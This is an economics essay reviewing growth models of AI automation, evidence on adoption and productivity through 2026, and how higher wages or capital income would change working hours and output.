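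In the simulations, a fixed 20 percent of output goes into new capital and a fixed share goes into research, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and the labour force grows by 1 percent a year. Research makes machines better, firms automate a task once machines do it more cheaply than workers, and the extra output pays for more research. Whether growth takes off depends on how large each gain in output is relative to the gain that led to it.

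In a version based on private business, 1 percent more output funds 1 percent more research. This produces a third of a percent more knowledge, which eventually raises output per worker by 0.95 percent. That gain funds more research, but each round adds slightly less than the last, so the total is finite (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 19). A labour force that grows by 1 percent a year can therefore support growth of 19 percent a year in the very long run. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Each 1 percent rise in output then leads to a further rise of 2.06 percent, so each round is larger than the one before and growth explodes.

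Growth takes surprisingly long to accelerate in both versions because people still do the last bottleneck tasks. In the first, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that something the model omits, such as energy, would limit growth first. Actual US growth is about 2.5 percent, so the economy is not yet on the faster path.

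Long-run growth depends on whether machines ever take over those last tasks. If they do, growth explodes even in the version based on private business. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the private-business version, these paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from several decades of data which one we were on.

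The figure of 0.95 is also uncomfortably close to one. Jones and Tonetti provide a shortcut for estimating it from data:

*gain after one round ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ output growth*

With 0.5 percent for people's improvement, an automation rate of 1.7 percent a year, σ at 0.3 and output growth of 3 percent, the answer is about one. Raising σ alone to 0.5 gives 1.3, and growth would then explode even in the private-business version. Halving the automation rate, in case ChatGPT overstated it, gives less than 0.6, and long-run growth would be only about 1.3 percent a year. The historical data are too imprecise to establish whether the loop is strong enough for growth to explode.

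### A workforce made of computing power

GATE models another route to fast growth, in which society invests in chips, data centres, and research on hardware and software. More computing power for training lets AI do more tasks, and the remaining computing power runs "digital workers" that do those tasks alongside people. An economy can then accumulate labour, and the model gradually approaches the *Y = AK* case.

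GATE's growth rates are high long before then, exceeding 20 percent when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Part of the reason is probably that a one-time gain arrives within a few years. GATE's default elasticity between tasks is about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti use. With an elasticity of 0.6, making 30 percent of tasks free raises output about 2.5-fold in the labour-only example, or 20 percent a year if the gain is spread over five years. With an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise 1.7-fold, or 11 percent a year over the same period.

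The speed also depends on enormous investment. The model assumes a single planner who knows how AI will develop and invests to maximize the value of consumption over time. According to Epoch AI, this planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. By comparison, the Stargate project, led by OpenAI, involved commitments of $500 billion. The planner's figure barely changes if AI developers capture only a small part of the benefits of their research, but it falls to about 15 percent of world output when the model includes uncertainty about how much AI can automate. Epoch AI says it can't determine why actual investment is still so far below this level. It sees the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but investors may equally have noticed obstacles that are missing from the model.

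The GATE model, announced in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), ignores one obstacle to growth by letting digital workers replace people in physical jobs without any robots. Its default run also has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely. Still, the acceleration is hard to remove. When Epoch AI combined the two constraints on investment with the assumption that displaced workers never find other work, growth was still 12 percent a year by the time AI could do 40 percent of tasks. GATE also understates growth in one respect, because it leaves out all technological progress outside AI. Models of this kind usually predict that growth levels off after full automation, but automated research in other fields could keep it rising.

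Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, skips the question of how an economy builds its computing power and asks what happens once it has a great deal of it. The starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Restrepo defines as the ability to do every kind of useful work with some finite amount of computing power. If computing power keeps growing, machines eventually take over all work that growth depends on. People may keep work that growth does not depend on, perhaps in the arts or hospitality. In the simple case where growth depends on every kind of work, output becomes:

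*output = constant × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all workers)*

Before AGI, people and computers make each other more productive. In this formula, their contributions are simply added together, so a worker is worth the computing power needed to replace them. As computing power grows, the human contribution becomes a negligible share of the total, and output grows at the same rate as computing power.

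That limit may be some way off. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. The comparison is crude, because AI already does many tasks with far less computation than a brain, but it suggests that people's contribution would not become negligible as soon as AGI arrived.

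Restrepo also finds that automated science raises growth without causing a singularity. Output grows at the rate of computing power times (1 + 1/β), or a third faster than computing power if β is 3. Growth could still be explosive. Between 1980 and 2007 the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold, or 29 percent a year, and at that pace a β of 3 implies economic growth of about 40 percent a year.

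Restrepo's model has no singularity because it assumes that computing power grows at a rate set outside the model. Suppose instead that society spends a fixed share of output on computers. Research keeps raising the output from each computer, so the same share buys ever more of them, and growth accelerates without limit however large β is. Restrepo thus differs from Trammell and Korinek mainly over whether a richer economy can build computers faster. It surely can to some extent, and the practical question is how soon chip factories, power plants and raw materials become bottlenecks.

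### What the models assume about hours and saving

| Source | Human hours | Saving and investment |
|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Korinek | Fixed | A constant share of output, or households that respond to the return on capital |
| Jones and Tonetti | Labour force grows by 1 percent a year | A fixed 20 percent of output goes into capital, and another fixed share into research |
| GATE | Labour grows at a set rate; displaced workers either all move to other tasks or all leave work | A planner chooses investment to maximise the value of consumption |
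| Restrepo | A fixed supply of each skill | No saving decision; computing power grows at a set rate |

None of these models includes people's choice of how much to work. The GATE paper lists the choice between consumption and leisure among its omissions, and the others take the amount of labour as given, regardless of people's earnings or wealth.

The effect of shorter working hours depends on how far automation has gone. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if a few essential tasks always need people, output eventually becomes proportional to human labour, so a population that worked a fifth fewer hours would produce a fifth less. Shorter hours would also weaken the research loop. In the private-business version of the model, the long-run growth rate of 19 percent is proportional to the growth rate of labour. If the number of workers rose by 1 percent a year while each worker cut their hours by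 half a percent a year, total hours would grow half as fast and the long-run rate would be 9.5 percent.

Under full automation, the same cut in hours would hardly reduce GDP. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that nobody would miss our work in a world with AGI.

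## How long output takes to respond, and what the data show so far

In most of the growth models, firms hand a task to machines as soon as they can do it more cheaply than people. Real firms take longer. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882, but electricity raised the productivity of American factories mainly in the 1920s. Businesses began buying computers in the 1950s, yet Messer (2026) recalls in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that Robert Solow could still write in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth in the United States picked up about a decade later.

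### Adoption

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) describe the usual order of events. A technology gets better and cheaper, then firms adopt it and invest, and productivity rises across the economy only after that.

The Richmond Fed notes that AI has spread faster than personal computers and the internet did at comparable stages. By August 2025, 55 percent of Americans and 37 percent of workers used generative AI, according to *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026).

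Counting users overstates how much work AI does, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user. Korinek and colleagues therefore estimate use task by task for their scenarios. They put the tasks that AI affected in mid-2026 at 14 percent of all work and assume that people used AI a tenth of the times they did those tasks, so AI was involved in 1.4 percent of the economy's work. With their estimates of the gain on each task and a labour share of 60 percent, Hulten's theorem gives a total rise in TFP of 0.25 to 0.4 percent since 2024.

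That estimate is probably too low, because the data on affected tasks date from late 2025 and give half weight to work that AI only assists. But even if AI use had been three times as high, TFP would have risen by only about 1 percent in total.

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason to expect a shorter delay than with steam. A new technology adds little to national productivity while the industry that makes it is tiny, however fast that industry improves. Steam-engine production reached 4 percent of GDP only in the 1860s, about a century after the technology first appeared. Software, which AI is changing first, already makes up about 4 percent of GDP in some economies.

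### Reorganisation and the productivity J-curve

Many early factories replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and left everything else as it was. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work. A firm that gives its staff an AI assistant but keeps the same approvals, meetings and job descriptions is at a stage similar to that of a factory that had only replaced its engine.

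Reorganising takes work, and much of that work produces nothing that statisticians count as output. Suppose a firm moves 10 of its 100 employees from serving customers to redesigning its procedures. Sales fall by about 10 percent while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops. The firm has in fact produced something valuable, a better way of working, but GDP leaves it out. Later the new procedures raise sales, and measured productivity jumps because the statistics never recorded the investment behind the gain. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper. The error in measured TFP growth is roughly:

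*error ≈ income share of unmeasured capital × its growth − unmeasured investment as a share of output × its growth*

Suppose unmeasured investment equals 2 percent of output and grows by 30 percent a year, while the capital it has created earns 1 percent of income and grows by 20 percent. Official figures then understate TFP growth by 0.4 points. Some years later, the investment might be 3 percent of output and growing by only 2 percent, while the capital earns 5 percent of income and grows by 10 percent. Official figures would then overstate TFP growth by about 0.4 points. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculated that US TFP in 2017 would be almost 16 percent above its official level if the figures counted the unmeasured investment that went with computers and software.

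Messer, who founded a company that sells AI to businesses, expects AI to appear in the productivity data within five to eight years, compared with about fifteen for computers. The evidence for this is thin and comes largely from what the company observes among its own customers. The J-curve also calls for caution, because people can use it to explain away any disappointing figure. If it explains weak productivity growth now, firms should already be spending heavily on new procedures, training and data. A firm that only buys AI subscriptions is not building the capital that would raise its productivity later.

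### Building capital

Higher TFP raises output immediately, but the rest of the eventual gain arrives only as firms build more capital. In Solow's model, with a labour share of 60 percent, depreciation of 5 percent and normal growth of 2 percent, the economy closes about 4 percent of the remaining gap each year. A 3 percent rise in TFP would therefore raise output by 3 percent at once, by 4 percent after about 16 years, and by 5 percent in the end.

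AI could shorten this delay. Builders can finish a data centre in a year or two, and investors anywhere in the world can pay for it, so the United States does not have to wait for its own households to save more. But suppliers are already struggling to keep up. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that prices have climbed for goods that go directly into data centres, such as memory chips. Some of the extra spending therefore pays for higher prices rather than more equipment.

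### Moving displaced workers

Half of the fourfold gain in the earlier example with free tasks came from people moving to the work that remained. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, studies what happens when too many people have to move at once. Displaced workers in this model wait to retrain, and the number who finish each year depends on the length of the queue:

*completions = capacity × (1 − e^(−ρ × people waiting ÷ capacity))*

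Here ρ is the rate at which people finish when nobody has to wait. Doubling the number of people waiting nearly doubles completions when the queue is short, but as the queue grows, completions approach the system's capacity and each person waits longer. Some people give up while waiting and leave the labour force, for example by retiring early or claiming disability benefits.

Levy Yeyati compares two paths that eventually automate the same amount of work. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast path. Retraining capacity is 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, just enough to cover peak displacement on the slow path. Displacement on the fast path peaks at about 8.7 percent a year. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good is 8 percent on the slow path and 26 percent on the fast path. If AI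 displaced a third of all workers, under 3 percent of the workforce would leave for good on the slow path and nearly 9 percent on the fast path.

The fast path can still be worth taking because it delivers the productivity gain sooner. In Levy Yeyati's accounting, it raises market output overall if the remaining gain in labour productivity is at least 12 percent. The threshold for welfare is lower, at 7.2 percent, because people who leave work gain free time, which has some value. These numbers are based on a fixed training capacity, but governments and firms could add places if they anticipated the displacement. The 26 percent is an extrapolation, since the exit rate of 8 percent comes from workers displaced in ordinary times.

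### What happened to hours after earlier improvements in technology

Hours worked can fall when technology improves, even if no workers are waiting to retrain. In the 1980s, economists expected the opposite, because a popular theory of business cycles held that better technology raises wages and so leads people to work more.

Jordi Galí tested this in *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle* (1999). He assumed that only technology can permanently change output per hour, and used that assumption to separate technological improvements from everything else that affects hours and productivity. After technology improved, hours worked fell and stayed lower for some time in the United States and most other large rich economies. When something else raised output, such as higher demand, hours and productivity rose together.

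Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball found a similar result with a different method in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (2006). TFP is a poor measure of technology from one year to the next, because busy firms work their staff and machines harder and so appear more productive. Basu, Fernald and Kimball corrected for this in each industry, using changes in hours per worker as a sign of how hard firms were using both. When the corrected measure rose, hours and business investment fell sharply at first, while output hardly changed. After several years, hours and investment had returned to normal and output was much higher.

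Weak demand can explain this. If firms can suddenly produce 3 percent more with the same hours but change their prices only occasionally, customers have little reason to buy 3 percent more straight away. If sales rise by only 1 percent, firms need about 2 percent fewer hours. Hours recover as firms cut prices or the central bank lowers interest rates, because demand then catches up. How far hours fall therefore depends partly on the central bank. In a 2003 paper, Galí, David López-Salido and Javier Vallés found that US hours fell clearly after technology improved in the decades before 1979, and much less afterwards, when the Federal Reserve did more to let demand grow with productive capacity.

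Galí's finding drew several challenges. Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Robert Vigfusson showed in 2003 that it depends on how hours enter the statistical model. Galí had mainly used the change in hours from quarter to quarter. When Christiano and his colleagues used the level of hours per person instead, hours rose after technology improved. Fernald replied in 2007 that this reversal comes from long-lasting shifts in productivity growth in the early 1970s and mid-1990s, and that hours fall in both versions after adjusting for those shifts. V.V. Chari, Patrick Kehoe and Ellen McGrattan raised a more basic problem in 2008 by applying this kind of method to artificial data from a model in which better technology raises hours. They found that the method could wrongly show a fall. Their criticism applies less to Basu, Fernald and Kimball, who measured technology directly.

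The kind of technology may matter too. In 2006, Jonas Fisher found that hours rise after advances that make equipment cheaper, because firms rush to invest. In 2011, Michelle Alexopoulos measured innovation by counting new books about technology, and found that employment rose after the count increased. Neville Francis and Valerie Ramey also showed that hours could fall without sticky prices, if people are slow to change their spending habits and firms cannot invest quickly.

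On balance, a general improvement in productivity probably lowers hours worked for a year or two, but the case for this is weaker when a technology arrives with an investment boom.

Demand is also strong at present. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, notes that when the AI boom arrived, US employment was already about as high as the Federal Reserve thinks sustainable, and inflation was above the Fed's target. Working hours would be more likely to fall if the investment boom ended just as firms learned to do more with fewer people.

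### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues build several of these delays into one model of the US economy. Firms adopt AI gradually, capital responds only partly by 2030, and displaced workers have to search for jobs. Each scenario is a set of assumptions about AI, with no probability attached.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks that AI affects, as a share of all work | 20% | 30% | 50% |
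| How often people or firms use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving when they do | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
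| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work that involves AI: 4, 12 and 30 percent. Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and used their answers as inputs to the model. In the median result, GDP was 8.6 percent higher by 2030, close to the substantial scenario.

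Unemployment rises because cognitive workers lose jobs faster than other occupations absorb them. In normal times, an unemployed person's job search outside their own group of occupations is only 17 percent as effective as a search within it. This falls to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one. Wages in cognitive work also adjust slowly, each year closing half of the gap to the level that would employ everyone. If wages adjusted at once in the extreme scenario, cognitive workers' pay would end up 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of these workers would be unemployed.

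The rise in GDP depends heavily on how much the supply of capital responds to higher returns. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what its owners can charge for its use, which makes GDP 32 percent higher in the extreme scenario. If the capital stock grew by only 1 percent, GDP would be 21 percent higher. If investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return, GDP would be 43 percent higher.

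Even the 32 percent requires a very large amount of investment. Capital in the model is normally worth about three and a half years of GDP, so a 56 percent larger capital stock requires nearly two more years' worth, almost all of it added between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. That is more than half of GDP every year on top of normal investment, which takes about a fifth. The substantial scenario needs roughly 14 percent of GDP a year. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply, and defend this by pointing to world capital markets and the speed of building data centres. The extreme scenario still looks out of reach by 2030 unless AI can take over work with far less capital than in the model.

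Four omissions matter for interpreting the scenarios, and the most important here is that the model fixes labour supply. The labour force grows by a third of a percent a year in every scenario, and nobody works fewer hours as they get richer. If people worked 5 percent fewer hours in the substantial scenario, GDP would be nearly 3 percent lower at first and about 5 percent lower once capital had adjusted, which would remove between a third and three fifths of the gain from AI.

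The model also leaves out shortfalls in demand. Workers who lose their jobs in the model do not reduce other firms' sales by spending less, so actual output and employment could both be lower than the table suggests. The model also omits rapid progress in robotics, so AI never takes over physical work, and output could be higher than the table suggests for that reason. Faster research does not speed up automation in the model either, which rules out the feedback loops behind explosive growth.

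### What the latest figures show

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This means the economy grew by about 1.1 percent in those three months and would grow by 4.3 percent if it kept up that pace for a year. The average since 1947 is 3.1 percent a year, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

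One strong quarter means little by itself. A chart by Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows that growth rose from 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 4 percent in the second, then fell to 0.2 percent by the fourth. In 2026 it was 2.1 percent in the first quarter (as estimated in July), 2.2 percent in the second and 4.3 percent in the third. Growth over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026 was therefore about 2.2 percent, which is ordinary for a year.

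The figures for productivity and hours cover the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out government and farms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives these revised figures:

| Nonfarm business sector | Output per hour | Output | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
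| Since the end of 2019, per year | 2.3% | 2.7% | 0.4% |

Output per hour grew by 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, and has averaged 2.2 percent annual growth since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore recovered from a weak period to roughly its long-run average. Nearly all of the past year's growth in output came from output per hour, because hours barely rose. We cannot infer from this alone whether AI contributed, since an ageing population and lower immigration also hold down total hours.

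Workers' share of output in this sector fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The usual figure of about 60 percent is for national income as a whole. We would expect the labour share to fall if machines were taking over work, but it can also fall when profits rise for other reasons.

Revisions to productivity data are large compared with any plausible effect of AI. The estimate of third-quarter productivity growth was revised from 3.6 percent to 4.9 percent. The estimate of growth over the year has risen from 2.1 percent, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, to 2.4 percent. A revision of that size would hide the entire effect that Acemoglu forecasts, which is less than a tenth of a point a year.

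### Spending on data centres

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because building a data centre counts as investment. But GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If an American company buys $1 billion of foreign chips, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion, and GDP does not change.

This explains much of the disagreement over how much AI has contributed to recent growth. Gizmodo collects three estimates for 2025. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of the year. The St. Louis Fed attributed 39 percent of growth in the third quarter to AI-related investment. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, said AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth over the year.

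The 92 percent figure covers ordinary computers and office software as well as AI, and doesn't separate imported equipment from domestic equipment. Because it is a share of growth, it also depends on how fast the economy grows. If investment contributes one percentage point, that is half of growth in an economy growing by 2 percent, but a quarter in one growing by 4 percent. The same caution applies to more recent figures. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculates that technology investment accounted for 50 percent of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, before subtracting imports.

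AI spending adds less to GDP growth once imports are subtracted, but the contribution is not always zero. Federal Reserve economists estimate that it added about 0.73 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at a rate of 2.1 percent. That figure is net of imported computers and parts, which subtracted 0.45 points, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software was about equal to imports of computers and chips, so the two roughly cancelled out. That comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which mostly uses American labour and adds to GDP.

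Furman has since turned to the more useful question of how large the economy would be without the boom. A simulation with the Federal Reserve's model suggests that building data centres has raised the level of GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Including the rise in share prices, which makes households richer and encourages them to spend, brings the total to 0.6 percent. The simulation also allows for higher interest rates, which discourage other investment such as housing. Because the model is nearly symmetrical, an end to the boom would lower GDP by about as much as the boom has raised it.

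### Productivity gained by using AI

We can't tell from that spending whether firms that use AI produce more with the same labour and capital. Bontadini and colleagues argue that the official statistics already contain such a gain. US output per hour grew by 0.8 percent a year from 2012 to 2017 and by 2.0 percent a year from 2017 to 2024. They add up two contributions from software. The first is faster productivity growth in the software industry, multiplied by that industry's share of the economy. The second is growth in software per hour worked at other firms, multiplied by software's share of income. Together these account for half of the 2.0 percent and half of the acceleration.

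This is careful accounting, but it measures software rather than AI. Bontadini and colleagues start the later period in 2017 because researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, that year. But ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, and before then the pandemic pushed firms to buy software for remote work and online sales. Their figures imply that before 2017 software already contributed about 0.4 points a year. AI could therefore account for some of the additional 0.6 points, but it could account for all of them only if nothing else about software changed.

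Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. They think the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and they find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Furman sees signs of a small gain from AI "if you squint", but calls them debatable.

The strong third quarter does little to settle the matter. Spending by American consumers and businesses, excluding inventories, grew at an annual rate of 5.8 percent while hours worked did not rise. Firms may have met that demand by working their existing staff and equipment harder, an effect that Basu, Fernald and Kimball had to remove from their data. Productivity growth was also uneven. Over the year, productivity rose by 5.0 percent in nonfinancial corporations and fell by 0.1 percent in manufacturing,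 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Carollo and colleagues have the stronger case about the past, and it fits the estimate that AI was involved in only 1.4 percent of work by mid-2026. But their case is weak evidence about the next few years, because the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues differ by no more than a few tenths of a percent of GDP up to mid-2026, and nearly all of their divergence comes after 2027. An economy heading for the extreme scenario would so far have produced much the same figures as one heading for the modest scenario.

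## How higher pay and wealth change hours, and what that does to output

Most of these forecasts hold working hours fixed, even though an hour's pay might one day buy ten times as much, or people might receive a large income without working. The change in hours would depend on whether higher pay or greater wealth has the stronger influence, and the resulting change in GDP would depend on how much output still needs human work.

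### The choice of hours

Someone who works one more hour earns a wage, but the value of that wage to them depends on how much they already consume. The hour also has a cost in effort and free time, which rises with the length of the working week. People who can choose their hours go on working until the cost of one more hour matches the gain:

*w × C^(−σ) = χ × H^(1/φ)*

Rogerson and Violante, in *Labor supply*, a chapter of a graduate textbook, derive most of the standard results from this condition.

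On the left, w is the real hourly wage, C is consumption, and C^(−σ) is the marginal utility of consumption, meaning the value of one more dollar's worth of goods. If consumption doubles, that value halves when σ is 1 and falls to a quarter when σ is 2. (This σ has nothing to do with the elasticity between tasks, for which economists use the same letter.)

On the right, H is hours worked and φ is how readily people change their hours. With φ at 0.5, the unpleasantness of the last hour grows with the square of hours, so a 10 percent longer week makes that hour 21 percent more unpleasant. χ measures how much people dislike work, or how much they enjoy their free time, and it can change. Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Charles and Erik Hurst found that better computer games led young men to take much more leisure. AI that improved people's free time would reduce hours in the same way, even if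 wages stayed the same.

For small changes, the condition becomes:

*% change in hours = φ × (% change in wage − σ × % change in consumption)*

The wage term is the reason to work more, and the consumption term is the reason to work less. A raise usually changes both, which is why economists use several labour supply elasticities. Each answers a different question about what happens to hours when the wage rises by 1 percent:

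| Elasticity | What stays constant | Formula if all income is wages | With σ = 2 and φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch | The value of an extra dollar, which depends on lifetime wealth | φ | 0.5 |
| Hicksian | Well-being, because a cut in other income cancels the benefit of the raise | 1 / (1/φ + σ) | 0.25 |
| Marshallian | Neither; other income stays the same, so the raise makes the person richer | (1 − σ) / (1/φ + σ) | −0.25 |

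The last column describes a single person who would work more during a month of bonus pay but less after a permanent raise. If AI raises wages permanently, the Marshallian elasticity applies.

### A raise compared with a dividend

When people live entirely on their wages, consumption equals the wage times hours. Putting *w × H* in place of C gives:

*w^(1−σ) = χ × H^(1/φ + σ)*

Hours therefore change with the wage according to the Marshallian formula in the table. If σ is 1, the two reasons cancel and hours do not change with the wage. If σ is 2 and φ is 0.5, multiplying the wage by ten cuts hours by 44 percent, for example from 40 a week to about 22, so earnings rise only 5.6 times.

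| σ (with φ = 0.5) | Hours if the wage doubles | Hours if it rises tenfold | Earnings if it rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +11% | +43% | 14.3 times |
| 1 | no change | no change | 10 times |
| 1.75 | −13% | −37% | 6.3 times |
| 2 | −16% | −44% | 5.6 times |

Whether hours rise or fall depends only on σ, while φ affects the size of the change. In the bottom row, raising φ from 0.5 to 1 would increase the fall from 44 percent to 54 percent. The table also applies to people with some capital income, as long as that income grows at the same rate as their earnings.

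Growth in capital income alone has a much stronger effect on hours than growth in wages, because it makes people richer without raising the pay for an hour of work. Suppose capital income doubles a household's consumption while its wage stays the same. With σ at 1 and φ at 0.5, hours fall by 29 percent. If higher wages had caused the doubling, hours would not have changed. A household that used to earn and spend $60,000 would now spend $120,000, with about $77,600 coming from investments and $42,400 from work.

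If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone a dividend, the effect on hours would be the same. If the capital income goes to a few people, total hours fall much less, because everyone else still has only their wage.

People may also change their hours before AI affects their income. Households that expect AI to make them rich can start spending more now, and if their consumption rises by 10 percent at an unchanged wage, they want to work about 5 percent less. People who expect AI to cut their pay have an incentive to earn as much as possible while their job lasts.

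### Constant hours or slowly falling ones

Macroeconomists usually set σ to 1 or choose other preferences with the same result. In 1988, Robert King, Charles Plosser and Sergio Rebelo worked out which preferences allow hours to stay constant while wages grow forever, and their answer became the standard. Economists wanted constant hours mainly to match the American record. Hours per person in the United States were only slightly lower in 2019 than in 1950, although the country had become several times richer.

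Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, argue that this record is an exception. In 25 countries between 1870 and 1998, hours per person fell by a little under 0.5 percent a year, a rate that halves them in about 150 years. American hours fell by nearly 0.3 percent a year over the twentieth century as a whole. They held steady after the war because many more women took paid jobs, which offset the continuing fall in hours per worker.

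Boppart and Krusell therefore look for preferences that let hours fall at a steady rate while consumption grows at a steady rate. They prove that within each year utility has to depend on:

*C × v(H × C^(ν/(1−ν)))*

Here v is a function that falls as work rises, and ν (the Greek letter nu) measures how much more burdensome work becomes as people get richer. If ν is zero, consumption drops out of the brackets and the formula reduces to the standard preferences with constant hours. If ν is 0.2, a household that doubles its consumption finds the same working week as burdensome as if it were 19 percent longer.

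When productivity grows by a factor of γ each year, hours change by a factor of γ^(−ν) and output per person grows by a factor of γ^(1−ν). Boppart and Krusell use rough averages of 2 percent growth in productivity and a 0.4 percent fall in hours, which give a ν of about 0.2. The condition *w × C^(−σ) = χ × H^(1/φ)*, which belongs to their family of preferences, gives the same ν if σ is 1.75 and φ is 0.5.

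A ν of 0.2 means people take roughly a fifth of productivity growth as leisure. If output per hour doubled in 15 years, hours would fall by 13 percent, and output would grow by 3.8 percent a year instead of 4.7. If output per hour grew by 30 percent a year, output would still grow by 23 percent a year. That is below the usual threshold for explosive growth but far above normal, so if hours respond to productivity as strongly as they have in the past, the fall in hours could not by itself keep GDP growth normal during a productivity explosion.

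With the same ν of 0.2, going from a 40-hour week to a 15-hour week would take a 135-fold rise in productivity, which is why John Maynard Keynes was wrong to expect a 15-hour week by about now. That rise would take nearly 250 years at 2 percent annual growth, but only 32 years at 16.6 percent, the rate that would make people ten times as productive every 15 years.

Extrapolating from 150 years of slow growth to a sudden burst is risky, and economists also disagree about why hours fell. Lee Ohanian, Andrea Raffo and Richard Rogerson attribute much of the fall in rich countries after 1960 to higher taxes. Another explanation is that poor people work long hours to reach a minimum standard of living, and that further raises hardly affect their hours once they are well above it. If that minimum is a tenth of what people consume today, σ is otherwise 1 and φ is 0.5, hours can fall by at most another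 3.5 percent, however rich people become. By contrast, with a ν of 0.2, wages ten times as high would cut hours by 37 percent.

Rogerson and Violante regard this dispute as unresolved. The evidence seems to me to favour Boppart and Krusell's view, since hours kept falling in most rich countries long after their workers had risen above subsistence. They also point out that preferences estimated by Jonathan Heathcote, Kjetil Storesletten and Giovanni Violante from data on individual American households imply a ν of 0.18. Even so, Boppart and Krusell list tax cuts and stagnant median pay among the reasons American hours held steady in the postwar period. Both could matter again, because hours will not fall much if the typical worker's pay does not rise.

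### What studies of individual workers add

Researchers have learned most about temporary changes in pay, which reveal φ. Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette raised the commission of some bicycle messengers in Zurich by 25 percent for four weeks and found an elasticity above 1. Iceland charged no tax on wages earned in 1987, and a study of that year found an elasticity of about 0.4. *Intertemporal Substitution in Labor Supply* (Elminejad, Havranek and colleagues, 2024) collects more than 700 estimates of the Frisch elasticity, which average 0.5 both for whether people work and for how long. It concludes that this average is too high, because journals are more likely to publish some results than others.

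We can learn little about σ from these studies, since a month of higher pay makes nobody much richer. Permanent changes in pay are more informative, but the estimates vary widely. Keane (2011) surveyed the literature in *Labor Supply and Taxes* and found an average Hicksian elasticity of 0.31. For people who live on their wages, that average implies a σ of about 1.2 if φ is 0.5, so higher pay would reduce hours slightly. If φ is 0.4, it implies a σ of about 0.7, and higher pay would increase hours. Estimates of φ differ by well over 0.1, so average elasticities can't establish whether higher pay would increase or reduce hours in the long run.

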